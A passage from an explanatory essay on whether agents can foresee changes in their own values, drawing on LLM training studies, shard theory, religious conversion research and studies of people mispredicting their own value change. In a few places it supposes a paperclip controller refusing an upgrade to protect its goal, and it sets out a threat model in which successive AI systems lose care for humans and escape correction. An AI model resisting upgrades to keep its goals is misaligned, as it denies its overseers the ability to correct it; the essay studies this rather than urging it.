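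Real training can change values faster than this. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) put 550 questions on contested topics to copies of language models saved throughout training. Another model judged whether each answer was for, against or neutral. Training one small model on real chatbot conversations raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on practice tasks in following instructions hardly increased neutral answers, but it raised the probability of an answer in favor of immigration by 0.15. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changed little, because the two answers in a pair tended to express similar values.

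The stance a model takes in an answer isn't necessarily a terminal value, but the second result shows that training it on one thing can shift its stance on another. A check on every update could also miss a fast change, since a rise of 0.38 spread evenly over 100 updates is less than 0.004 per update.

An AI that knows what its training data contains may also mispredict how training will change its values. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions that pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. They varied the share of answers from each group. On questions covered in training, models that didn't reason before answering gave more one-sided answers than the training data. A model that expected its opinions to match the mix in its training data would therefore have underestimated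 the change. Reasoning before answering mostly removed the exaggeration, though the models still moved towards the group that supplied more of the answers.

### When existing values hold a new one in check

Peli Grietzer, a contributor to the discussion of shard theory, argues that an agent can try new things fairly freely without being very vulnerable to value drift. He imagines a man who cares about mathematics, studies it every evening and knows little about drugs. Someone gives him ketamine, and he takes it before studying. He has a good time, so credit assignment strengthens the habit of taking ketamine before studying. But he also learns that the studying went terribly. Because his love of mathematics is already strong and the new habit is still weak, he doesn't do it again.

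The man doesn't need a theory of his own values for this. A single bad evening can teach him what the drug does to his work, whereas reward usually builds a habit gradually. As another participant put it, updates to the agent's predictions can "outpace" credit assignment.

Grietzer suggested testing the idea in a computer game that rewards an agent for jumping high. After some training, the game would introduce green potions that make the agent jump lower but multiply its reward enough that it earns more overall. He expected the agent to try the potions and then avoid them, though he said the outcome might depend on whether it learned about the weaker jumps before the new habit grew strong. When someone asked later, he had not yet run the experiment.

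His argument is convincing for cases like the ketamine, where the man can compare tonight's work with last night's, but it depends on the harm being obvious and quick. Alice's first visit to church damages nothing she cares about, so nothing prompts her to protect her atheism. Similarly, a controller that loses 0.2% of its concern for paperclips makes as many paperclips the next day as it did the day before. The check also comes after the first exposure, which may be too late if the first reward is as large as the one from cocaine.

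Herd makes a similar distinction in the discussion of *The alignment stability problem* (2023). He credits Turner with a strong case that an agent's dominant shards will try to prevent value drift. He thinks this may protect an agent's central value from sudden change, but that Turner's argument doesn't address "slow subtle drift over time" or show that an agent with many goals will keep them all.

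Liu and colleagues found that the strength of existing preferences matters in language models too, but that its effect depends on the training method. They gave eleven copies of a model different political leanings and then trained each copy again. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, a roughly even mixture of Democratic and Republican answers made every copy agree with both parties about equally. With direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, an even mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to shift.

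This doesn't test Grietzer's explanation, since the models couldn't choose what they learned from or avoid a lesson that had gone badly. It also suggests that resistance has a drawback, because a preference that has already drifted may be just as hard to change back.

### Drift across successors

An agent can also lose a value when it builds a replacement for itself. In *Value drift threat models*, Garrett Baker (2023) imagines an advanced AI with a thousand values, or "shards", one of which is care for humans. It builds a successor, which builds another, and each has slightly different values. Some values, such as seeking power and making tools, are useful in almost any environment, so every generation has a reason to acquire them again, but nothing similar restores care for humans. Each successor may understand "care" a little differently, and once the AI is powerful enough, nobody outside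 it can correct the change.

An agent can also lose values through the way it makes decisions about a successor. People care about having fun, but when they write moral philosophy and have to justify every claim, they tend to describe a world with little fun in it. Baker suggests that an AI designing its successor might likewise leave out values that guide its everyday decisions. A few strong shards might also dominate the design, so that the successor inherits only the values those shards promote. One reader objected that a momentous decision can still be easy, as when an all-powerful being asks whether to destroy everything and you only have to say no. Baker answered that the decision becomes much harder if the being instead offers to guarantee that humans will always exist, because you then have to check whether its definition of a human exactly matches yours.

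Values can pass from one model to another through material that seems unrelated to them. Liu and colleagues distilled their opinionated models, using them as teachers for smaller ones. The smaller models picked up the teachers' preferences even though the training material contained no explicit questions of opinion. The values survived here, whereas Baker worries that they will disappear. But an agent that searched the training material for opinions would not have found what its successor was about to learn, so it could unknowingly pass on a value that had already drifted.

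Baker considers what an AI might do if it does notice its values changing from one generation to the next. It might stop the process, or it might be unable to, like an addict trying to quit heroin. Or it might conclude that the change is correct moral reasoning, as people do when they look back on the shift from accepting slavery to abhorring it. Most people would say that shift really was progress, so an agent that calls a change in its values progress isn't always wrong. But an AI that had come to care less about humans could also call the change progress, just as the assistant studying ethics could explain away confidentiality.

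## What conversion and deconversion show about foresight

Alice's conversion is invented, but researchers have followed real people as they changed their faith. Conversion means adopting a faith or a comparable outlook along with its values, and deconversion means giving one up. Either can change what a person wants for its own sake, so both offer some evidence of whether people foresee such changes.

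### Friendship before belief

The best-known field study is *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), which describes a small group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the world to the state of the Garden of Eden by 1967. The paper disguises the group's name, but Richardson identifies it in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* as the early American branch of the Unification Church. Lofland and Stark collected data inside the group from early 1962 to mid-1963. They also interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who had taken an interest without joining. They counted 21 converts and had full information on 15.

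The converts had felt frustrated for years, tended to see their problems in religious terms, and had been looking for a faith that would solve them. They met the group at a turning point, such as a failed exam or a move to a strange town. Then they became close to a member, and nobody outside the group was close enough to hold them back. At first many only said they believed. They became fully committed through daily contact with committed members.

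Recruits grew fond of members while they still doubted the doctrine, and Lofland and Stark describe the last step of conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Lester, a graduate student, turned his life over to the group's American leader and was still trying to reconcile her teaching with his intellect weeks later.

These people wanted a new faith, so finding one can't have surprised them much, but they could hardly have predicted this one. Most had expected a vague "New Age" to arrive gradually, and came to expect a sudden end to the present world only when they converted. The group also hid its intentions, recruiting mainly by sending members to other religious gatherings, where they posed as fellow seekers. One young housewife met Lester at a retreat he was attending to recruit, and felt at once that he was her brother. Nothing about the retreat indicated that her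 values might change there.

People outside the group seldom noticed a conversion in progress either, because most converts had acquaintances nearby but no one who knew them well enough. A newly married student was an exception. He had grown close to Lester and the leader, but his wife tried to accept the doctrine and couldn't. One night he came in tears to say he was leaving, although he still thought the message was probably true. He lost his belief only months later. He left out of attachment to his wife, without having foreseen or rejected what the group would do to his values.

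Lofland and Stark's account fitted every convert with complete data, but they had built it from those same converts. According to Breschel, Lofland later said that he had meant it as an example of how to model one movement. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) compared the account with conversions to a Buddhist movement. They doubted most of its conditions for conversion, but not the importance of friendship and close contact.

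### Workshop guests

Most people who met the Unification Church never joined it. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker examined whether its British members had chosen to join or been brainwashed. Her surveys covered 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend, according to the research archive BRIN. The Spectator's review of the book (1984) reported that 10% of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

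If every guest had predicted that she wouldn't become a long-term member, 96 out of 100 would therefore have been right, even if they knew nothing about themselves, but the prediction would have been wrong for every guest who did become one.

The 4% figure could still have helped her decide whether to go. Suppose that, by her present values, becoming a full-time member would be 100 times as bad as an interesting weekend is good. She should then go only if her chance of becoming a member is below 1%, by the same rule that determines when the paperclip controller should refuse 5 clips. But she would need to know the figure and that the weekend was the kind of event it applied to.

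A better forecast would pick out the guests most likely to join. In *Psychological induction into the large-group*, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter tested guests at several points during a 21-day series of Unification Church workshops to find what set the joiners apart. Of all the guests, 71% left after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Those who stayed past the first two days felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. The joiners had weaker ties to people outside the group than the guests who dropped out later, but they did not believe more of the creed or feel closer to the group.

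A guest who examined her own beliefs after the first weekend would have learned little about whether she would join or drop out later. She would have learned more by asking who was waiting for her at home. An accurate report of an agent's current beliefs and desires can be a poor guide to what it will want next if the change depends mainly on its circumstances.

Joining is also only a rough sign of value change. Snow and Machalek (1983) object to treating membership as proof of conversion. A guest might move in for companionship and never adopt the church's values, or adopt some of them and go home.

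### Sudden conversions and remembered ones

Some converts report that their lives changed in a moment. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the psychologist William James suggested that such moments often complete a process below awareness, in which motives and ideas mature for some time and the person notices them only when they break through. He compared this to a forgotten name, which may come back only after one stops trying to recall it.

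If James is right, a sudden convert notices the change only after most of it has happened. He could not have foreseen it by introspection, though someone watching him might have. But James relied heavily on converts' own testimony, and it is easy to find signs of preparation in a life once one knows how it turned out. A man who converts in May will remember a sermon that moved him in January, which he might have forgotten had he stayed an atheist. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) describe a more recent school of researchers who see conversion as a gradual and rational search. People who search in this way expect to change, even if they don't know what they will become.

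We cannot tell from converts' memories which picture is right. David Snow and Richard Machalek argued in *The Sociology of Conversion* (1984) that converts rewrite their life stories to fit their new outlook. Everybody does this kind of revision to some extent, and McKinnon notes that religious conversion typically makes it sharper. Laboratory studies find related errors in how people who have not converted remember their past attitudes.

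A convert's new outlook may even determine whether she remembers expecting the change. In the group that Lofland and Stark observed, converts learned that spirits had been preparing them to see the truth. A member who accepted this would look back and find signs that she had been moving toward conversion for years. A convert to a church that prizes sudden rescue from sin has a reason to remember her conversion as unexpected. If a researcher asked both women whether they had seen the change coming, the first might say yes and the second no, even if their earlier lives had been alike.

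Greil and Rudy point out in *What Have We Learned from Process Models* that Lofland and Stark's model rests on life histories, and that converts may have exaggerated how unhappy they had been. But Lofland and Stark also observed the group while some of the converts' friendships were forming, so their evidence for those friendships doesn't depend only on converts' memories.

### What prospective studies can repair

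A prospective study measures people before anyone knows which of them will change. For *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, Hui, Cheung and colleagues surveyed 455 people in Hong Kong and Macau who were not Protestants. Over three years, 46 of them (about 10%) became Protestants.

At the start, the future converts' personality, personal values and general beliefs about the world did not distinguish them from the others. Having close friends who took part in religious activities did not distinguish them either. The only measured belief that predicted conversion was that there is only one true religion. People who held it had about 19 times the odds of converting, though this estimate is uncertain because it comes from 46 converts. James defined conversion as the process by which a divided and unhappy self becomes unified and happy. The converts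 partly fit this definition, since they started out more anxious than a matched group of lasting non-believers and their anxiety then fell more sharply.

The finding about friends does not necessarily contradict Lofland and Stark, because the two studies measured different things. Hui and colleagues asked only once, at the start of their study, whether a participant's closest friends were religious. Lofland and Stark described friendships that often began when a person first met the group. A participant with no religious friends at the first survey could have made one the following week.

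Compared with matched groups of 92 lasting Christians and 92 lasting non-believers, the converts came to care more about benevolence and tradition and less about achievement. They also came to care less about conformity, although earlier research had found that Christians value it more than other people do. Hui and colleagues suspect that joining a minority faith in a secular city requires some willingness to stand out. The converts' personalities did not change in any distinctive way.

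These comparisons don't depend on converts' memories, but they have other weaknesses. Hui and colleagues warn that the small number of converts limited what their tests could detect, so values that seemed not to predict conversion may have had a modest effect. The questions about tradition also fitted together poorly as a single measure, which makes the apparent rise in that value less certain. Because the researchers measured values only at the start and the end, they can't tell whether converts' values changed before or after they began calling themselves Christians.

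The researchers did not ask people whether they expected to convert. The study shows that future converts could not easily be identified from a questionnaire, but they may have known something that the questionnaire didn't measure. To find out, researchers would have to ask participants every few months how likely they were to change their religion and what they would then care about. Future converts would show some foresight if they put their chances at 40% when the overall rate was 10%, but no special foresight if they gave the same answer as everyone else.

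### Leaving a faith

Leaving a religion is common. In the Pew Research Center report *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) found that 35% of American adults had left their childhood religion, while 56% still identified with theirs. The other 9% were raised without a religion and still had none. Most of those who left did so by age 30. In Hong Kong, half of all adults have left their childhood religion, according to an earlier Pew survey reported by Christianity Today (2024).

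Many of these people describe no moment of decision. According to Religion Unplugged's *Most Americans Stick With Childhood Faith*, 46% of Americans who had left their childhood religion said they stopped believing its teachings, and 38% said they had "gradually drifted away". People could give more than one reason, so the groups overlap. The answers also rely on memory, and someone who agonised over leaving may later remember it as gradual.

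The fullest accounts come from the United States and Germany. In *Deconversion*, Streib, Hood and colleagues (2009) studied people who had left religious groups ranging from established churches to fundamentalist ones. Streib (2012), in a handbook chapter also titled *Deconversion*, reports that the sample included 129 deconverts and 1,067 members who had stayed in the same groups, and that 99 of the deconverts told their stories in interviews. The stories fell into four types, which differ in how much the person could have foreseen.

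- In the pursuit of autonomy, people slowly step away from a faith they grew up with and had taken for granted.
- People "debarred from paradise" had joined a group with great hopes, often of healing an old wound, and left it in disappointment.
- Others leave a mainstream church to find more structure and intensity, often in a stricter group.
- Lifelong seekers try one community after another and leave each when it no longer meets their needs.

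The seekers expect to move on, though they may not know where. The disappointed converts failed to predict what membership would be like, since they had expected it to last for life. The people who pursued autonomy most resemble the controller that reads its records. They changed over a long period in an environment they had never thought to question, and their stories contain no obvious point when they could have asked whether their values were about to change.

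The deconverts scored higher than members on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity about new ideas. In the United States, deconverts averaged 46.9 and members 38.6. But the researchers measured both groups after the deconverts had left, so openness may have led people to leave or grown once they were out. The interviews began by asking what had happened in the person's life "before and after this change", which invites a story with a turning point. Universität Bielefeld's *Deconversion* reports that the researchers interviewed 53 of the participants again after ten years.

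Prospective studies suggest that deconversion begins well before people leave their faith. In *Psychological changes during faith exit*, Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018) followed 632 Chinese Protestants, 188 of whom left their faith within three years. During that time the leavers' personality, beliefs and values changed much as those of other Christians did, except that the leavers came to believe more in fate and care more about novelty and excitement, and their belief in the benefits of religion fell further. At the first survey, the future leavers' beliefs and values already resembled those of non-believers in other studies more than those of believers. Hui and colleagues conclude that the changes might have begun long before anyone left.

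In *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, Chen and Streib (2026) looked further back, using data on 502 people over many years. Those who deconverted had, about eight years earlier, seen less truth in their religion's texts and teachings and rated themselves as less religious.

The leavers may once have shared their church's values and lost them before the first survey, in which case leaving only revealed an earlier change. Or they may never have held those values strongly, so little changed apart from their membership. A study that starts with adults can't distinguish these cases, because the difference in values already exists when it begins. In the first case, a member who asks whether leaving will change what he cares about is asking too late, because he will judge the answer by values that have already changed.

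### Opting, converting and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished three ways people change their lives and themselves. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she argues that the standard theory of rational choice fits middle-sized decisions, much as Newton's physics fits middle-sized objects. Her work came before L. A. Paul's on transformative experience (Oxford University Press blog, 2021).

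A person who opts knows that she faces a large choice that will change her and that she can't easily undo. She might be deciding whether to have a child, or whether to emigrate. A person who converts, in Ullmann-Margalit's narrower sense of the word, changes dramatically and finds the new way of life so compelling that she doesn't weigh it against the old one. A person who drifts carries on with ordinary life, makes one small decision after another, and sees only in retrospect that they added up to a large change.

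Only opting reliably includes a moment when a warning could come. The person has stopped to choose and knows that her values are at stake, as Gandhi does when he reads the label on the pill. In a dramatic conversion, the new outlook is already compelling when the person becomes aware of it, so a warning would have to come during whatever preparation preceded the conversion. Drifting offers many moments for a warning, but each step looks too small to need one. Alice could have stayed at home on any of a dozen Sundays, but no single visit converted her.

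The same change can involve more than one of the three. Lofland and Stark describe a woman who agreed with the group's doctrine but still lived alone. Members spent about 11 months persuading her to move into their shared house. She may have drifted into agreement, but moving in was a definite step, and she could have asked then what living there would do to her. Within two months she had gone from lukewarm belief to total dedication.

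People can also turn drifting into opting by setting a date to decide whether to continue. Alice might have arranged to talk to an atheist friend after her tenth visit to church. The friend would have noticed changes that Alice had got used to, though he couldn't have made her want to reverse them.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

Religious change resembles value change in an AI in two ways. It often results from things people do for other reasons, such as seeing friends, just as the controller reads its records to reduce breakdowns. It also often works by means other than argument. A recruit who checked every doctrine for errors would still have missed the effect of her growing friendships, just as a controller that checked its records for false claims would miss the effect of being rewarded while it read them.

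People also tend to approve of the change afterwards. The woman who moved into the shared house was soon asking why she had not given up her "self-centered life" earlier. Her testimony alone doesn't show that the move helped her discover what she really wanted, because someone whose values had simply changed would say the same, as the assistant that studied ethics would about confidentiality. Nor does it show that she would have agreed to the change beforehand, and her 11 months of reluctance suggest that she might not have.

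These similarities show that intelligent agents can change their values in this way, but not how often an AI would. Barker's 4% and Hui and colleagues' 10% come from people in particular places who met particular churches, so they are not estimates of the chance that a batch of maintenance records will change the controller's goal.

The most important difference is that software can be copied. A guest can't attend a workshop in advance to find out what it would do to her, but a controller can send copies of itself. Suppose some experience changes the goal of 4% of the copies that go through it, depending on chance events. A trial with one copy would miss the danger 96% of the time. With 74 copies, the chance of seeing at least one change would be

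1 − 0.96^74 ≈ 0.95

With a saved copy, engineers can also run the test for value change. They can give the saved version of the controller what the later version has learned and see what it chooses, which nobody can do with the woman who lived alone. They would have to supply the facts without training it on them, because the training might change its goal as well. Engineers can also log everything the system does and inspect its internal numbers. This gives them better evidence than a convert's memories, but they still have to work out which numbers matter, and they have to check the log before the goal changes for it to be useful as a warning.

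An AI may also lack the need to belong, on which much of Lofland and Stark's account depends. Such an AI would not adopt anyone's opinions to keep a friend, but its values could still change because reward strengthens whatever accompanies it. For example, if developers train it to win its users' approval, that approval could influence its values much as friendship influenced the recruits.

The analogy is weakest where conversion changes beliefs but not deeper values. Several of the converts Lofland and Stark studied had longed for years to be important, rich or learned, and the group promised them a favored place in the coming kingdom. One member told people that early joiners would be "in on the ground floor of something big". A convert drawn by that promise may have changed his mind about how to become important while still wanting to be important. Among the 99 deconverts Streib's team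 interviewed, 24 left organized religion but kept their private beliefs and practices.

If a conversion mainly changes beliefs, people may not be at fault for failing to foresee it, because by van Fraassen's principle of Reflection they can't expect good arguments to move their beliefs in a known direction. This defense doesn't apply to changes in values, or to a recruit who comes to believe a doctrine because she is fond of her friends. She has no reason to treat her fondness as evidence for the doctrine, so she could predict that she will come to believe it and still disbelieve it now.

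Deeper values may not survive indefinitely either. The devout woman who goes on helping the poor after she loses her faith is an example of what researchers call religious residue. In an earlier version of their paper, Chen and Streib found signs of this residue, but it seemed to fade as religion became irrelevant to people's lives. According to BYU (2025), a report from a religious university, charitable giving, loyalty to one's group and respect for authority also weaken as people spend more time outside a faith. These are correlations, and people who stay away longest may have cared least to begin with. But if the pattern is causal, a change of belief can alter a person's values years later, when she no longer thinks of it as a risk.

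## How well people notice and predict changes in their own values

The researchers who followed converts in Hong Kong never asked them whether they expected to change. Psychologists have asked thousands of other people to predict how their values would change, and a few teams later checked whether the predictions were right. Other researchers have changed people's opinions, or the written record of them, and checked whether anyone noticed.

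### The end of history illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. At every age, people said they had changed a lot in the past decade but expected to change much less in the next. The "illusion" in the title is people's belief that they have only now become who they will always be.

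In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated the importance to them of ten basic values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as hedonism, success and security. Some participants, the reporters, then rated the same values as they would have ten years earlier. The others, the predictors, rated them as they expected to in ten years. For each person, the researchers averaged the size of the change across the ten values, ignoring whether each rose or fell. Someone who rates success 6 and security 4 today, and expects to rate both 5 in ten years, has an average predicted change of 1 across those two values.

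They then compared predictors with reporters ten years older, for example matching the forecasts of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds. The predictors expected less change than the reporters remembered. The gap, measured by a standardised coefficient similar to a correlation, was 0.46 for values, 0.19 for preferences and 0.14 for personality. Among the oldest participants, the gap for values was still 0.34.

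The study did not follow the predictors through the decade to check their forecasts, so the reporters may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality, using an American survey that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about nine years apart. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, the agreement between the two tests was 0.52. The agreement between reporters' present and remembered personalities was 0.51, and between predictors' present and expected personalities it was 0.65. The memories therefore implied about the right amount of change, and the forecasts too little. But the survey used a different questionnaire, and Jarrett (2013) points out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the researchers made no such check for values.

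### Why a good forecaster may predict no change

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a more basic problem. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (Psychological Statistics, 2013) explains it with an example. A man scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion. He expects to move 15 points in the next ten years, but he doesn't know in which direction. His best single forecast is the average of 35 and 65, which is 50, so the study would record that he expects no change.

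In symbols, let *c* be a person's present score, X the score in ten years and E the average over the possibilities. The vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored. The study measured

Predictors: | E(X) − *c* |

Reporters: E( | X − *c* | )

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, and it is larger whenever a person might move either way. In the example, the first is 0 and the second is 15. Predictors and reporters could therefore differ even if every forecast were as good as possible.

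Quoidbach and colleagues partly anticipated this. They simply asked 1,163 people either how much they had "changed as a person" or how much they would, and those predicting still expected less change than those looking back reported. Jarrett thinks this doesn't entirely remove the problem. According to Psychological Statistics, the effect largely disappeared when people reanalysed the raw data, although only some of the data allowed a proper test.

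The study of preferences has a similar weakness. In it, 7,130 people reported whether their favorite music, food, hobby and kind of vacation, and their best friend, were the same ten years ago, or predicted whether they would be the same in ten years. Suppose a woman thinks that each of the five has a 40% chance of changing. Her best answer is "the same" every time, so she predicts no changes, although she expects two on average. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to two categories. On the full scale the coefficient was 0.06, about a third of the published 0.19. A drop like this would be expected if part of the effect came from people who were unsure.

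For an AI trying to preserve its goal, the probability that the goal will change matters more than which goal it will most likely have. Suppose the paperclip controller estimates that an upgrade has a 20% chance of changing its goal to making staples and a 20% chance of changing it to making pins. Its most likely goal after the upgrade is still making paperclips, but it may refuse the upgrade because it has a 40% chance of losing that goal.

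### Following the same people

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) measured all three kinds of change in each of 155 college students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. The students rated their personalities and ten of Schwartz's values, and the graduating students also took a short knowledge test.

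Averaged over all the measures, students predicted 0.72 standard deviations less change than they went through, and they remembered 0.51 standard deviations less than had occurred. The difference between prediction and memory, the comparison that Quoidbach and colleagues relied on, was only 0.18 standard deviations.

Some of the apparent change was probably noise. Suppose a woman's concern for tradition never changes, but whenever someone asks, she is equally likely to rate it 5 or 7. Two ratings a year apart will differ by 2 points half the time, so she will seem to change by 1 point on average. Her forecast contains less of this noise because she makes it in the same session as her first rating. A ten-item personality test was the only measure that didn't fit the general pattern, and it gave more consistent results over two weeks than the five-item test. That is consistent with noise causing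 some of the apparent change, though a single exception can't prove it.

The study's other main finding is that students expected to improve more than they did. Random error affects this finding less, because it tends to cancel out when rises and falls are averaged together. Molouki and colleagues counted a rise in a value's importance as an improvement, because a separate group of 100 people said they would be pleased by a rise in nine of the ten values. About as many students declined as improved, but few predicted a decline. In the first group, students whose personality ratings fell had predicted an average rise of 3.62 points out of 100, but their ratings dropped by 12.25. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a gain of 7.73 points and gained 13.07. Students who declined also made larger errors than those who improved when predicting changes in their values.

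These students tended to overlook declines in their values, where something had come to matter less to them. This suggests that people may also have trouble predicting such declines, which are the changes that an agent protecting its goals most needs to predict.

An average can still misrepresent most of the people in a study, as a dispute about life satisfaction shows. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) followed 2,390 American adults who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their ratings ten years ahead. They found that 38% predicted the right amount of change, 26% too much and 36% too little. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalysed the survey and concluded that people systematically underestimate change. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied in *Life satisfaction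 and the 'end of history illusion'*, confirming that the average change was 0.97 points and the average prediction 0.82. Both results are correct, because most people didn't underestimate how much their satisfaction would change, but those who did pulled the average prediction below the average change.

### When people do expect their values to change

The gap between past and future change also depends on where people live. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, asked 82 British and 135 Chinese students about the same ten values. They calculated change from the ratings, as Quoidbach and colleagues had done, and also asked students to rate directly, from 1 to 7, how much their values had changed or would change.

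| Students | Past change, from ratings | Future change, from ratings | Past change, asked directly | Future change, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 1.61 | 1.09 | 5.10 | 3.83 |
| Chinese | 1.18 | 1.10 | 4.68 | 4.67 |

The British students showed the usual gap between remembered and predicted change (0.72 standard deviations in the ratings), and the Chinese students showed none. But in the ratings both groups predicted almost exactly the same amount of future change and differed only in how much past change they remembered, so the gap alone doesn't show that the British students were worse forecasters. Their average age was 22, and they were comparing themselves with their 12-year-old selves. When asked directly, though, the Chinese students expected more change than the British students. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes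 a comparison in which both Americans and Japanese showed the gap, but the Americans' gap was larger.

People can also expect change and be wrong about what it will be. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, asked 934 participants across four studies about their past, present and future values together, and participants did see their values as changing. In the first study, students expected to care more about equality and helpfulness, but also about wealth and power. When people's values actually change, these two groups of values usually move in opposite directions. The students may have been describing the people they hoped to become.

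Some predictions of stability are reasonably accurate. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over ten years but expected no further change. This pattern roughly matches what long-term studies have found at those ages.

People also overestimate how stable personality is in others. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much different characteristics change in the population between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants rated personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else, including health and income. Records of 166,971 people in four countries showed that personality changed about as much as many of the other characteristics, and often more. A flattering view of one's present self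 therefore can't fully explain the mistake.

### Projection bias

The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed a formula for this kind of error in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). Projection bias is the tendency to exaggerate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. In their model, the predicted utility of an option *c* is

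(1 − α) × u(*c*, *s′*) + α × u(*c*, *s*)

where *s* stands for the person's present tastes, *s′* for the tastes the person will have later, and α for the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. A person with α = 0 predicts correctly, and a person with α = 1 expects no change at all.

Suppose Alice, the atheist who started going to church with Rick, gives a Sunday service a value of 10 today and will give it 60 after a year of attendance. If α is 0.8, she predicts that she will give it 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20. She correctly expects to like church more, but she predicts only a fifth of the change. A value of 20 might seem compatible with remaining an atheist.

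She wrongly predicts what she will want. An agent that protects its goal also applies its present values to the future, but it does so deliberately, to judge the future. The agent makes a mistake only if it also expects its later self to act on those values, as the ignorant controller did when it expected to make paperclips after its goal had changed to staples.

Quoidbach and colleagues tried to show that such errors cost people money. They asked some of 170 adults what they would pay now for a concert in ten years by their current favorite band, and others what they would pay for a concert this week by their favorite band from ten years ago. The first group offered $129 on average and the second $80. Jarrett objects that the second group knew how their old favorites had turned out, and those bands might have made bad albums since. Much of the other evidence for projection bias concerns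 passing states such as hunger, so it isn't clear how large α would be for a lasting value.

### How stable adult values are

If values hardly change, it is sensible to predict that they will stay the same. Foad and colleagues note that most researchers treat values as stable, at least in the short term, and expect them to change mainly when a new situation forces people to adapt. Older people tend to care more about tradition and security and less about novelty, which suggests that values change slowly over a lifetime.

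Replication Index's *personality over time a historic review* (2021) describes one of the longest studies, which the psychologist E. Lowell Kelly began in the 1930s. He tested engaged couples and then tested them again 20 years later. For every value he measured, the two sets of scores were less correlated than scores taken a year apart. For example, some people had become more religious and others less.

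A correlation of this kind shows only whether people stay in the same order, so it can be high even when everyone's values have shifted together. If everyone's concern for tradition rose by exactly one point, the correlation would be perfect. Nor would it reveal the change if ten copies of the controller all read the same maintenance records and all lost the same amount of concern for paperclips.

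Because people's values are usually stable, someone who always predicts no change will usually be right, even without any foresight. The same is true of a guest at a Unification Church workshop who assumed she wouldn't join.

### Remembering a former opinion

In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), George Goethals and Richard Reckman tested whether people notice when their opinions change. They asked high-school students for their opinions on a range of issues, including whether to bus children to schools outside their neighborhoods to racially integrate the schools. Later they brought together groups of students who agreed about busing. They also placed in each group a student who was working for them and had prepared good arguments for the other side. These arguments changed many students' minds.

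The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned them that someone would check. Students who had not been through the discussion remembered their answers accurately. Those who had been persuaded remembered their original opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been. On average, those who had originally favored busing recalled having opposed it.

*Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change* (2018), by Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams, reports a similar error. People read a one-sided text about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Those who read a text they disagreed with were more likely to change their minds, and people's memories of their earlier beliefs shifted towards what they believed after reading.

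The students may have noticed the change when it happened, even though their memory was faulty later. One of them might have thought "that's a good point, I was wrong" during the discussion and forgotten it by the time she filled in the form. But noticing would have helped her little unless she wrote it down or acted on it at once. The controller needs a record of its original weights for the same reason.

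People can also remember more change than occurred. Guo and Spina describe earlier research in which students who had taken a skills course remembered their old skills as worse than they had reported at the time. The students believed the course had worked, so they remembered an improvement. People who think of themselves as constant tend to remember having been the same. In both cases, memory depends partly on people's beliefs about how people change, which may be why some converts remember a long preparation and others a sudden rescue.

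The students Molouki and colleagues studied underestimated how much they had changed in total, but their memories showed no overall bias towards improvement or decline. They were less biased when they looked back than when they looked ahead.

### Defending the opposite answer

People may fail to notice when they are given something other than what they chose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises the first experiment on this effect, known as choice blindness. Participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in 3 of the 15 trials used a card trick to give them the rejected face instead. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some justified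 their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) extended the experiment from choices between strangers' faces to moral opinions, which may matter more to people. Participants marked how far they agreed with statements about moral principles and current controversies. The experimenters then secretly reversed two of the statements while leaving the marks in place. For example, someone who had agreed that the government should not be allowed to monitor e-mail might now appear to have agreed that it should. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of their two. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

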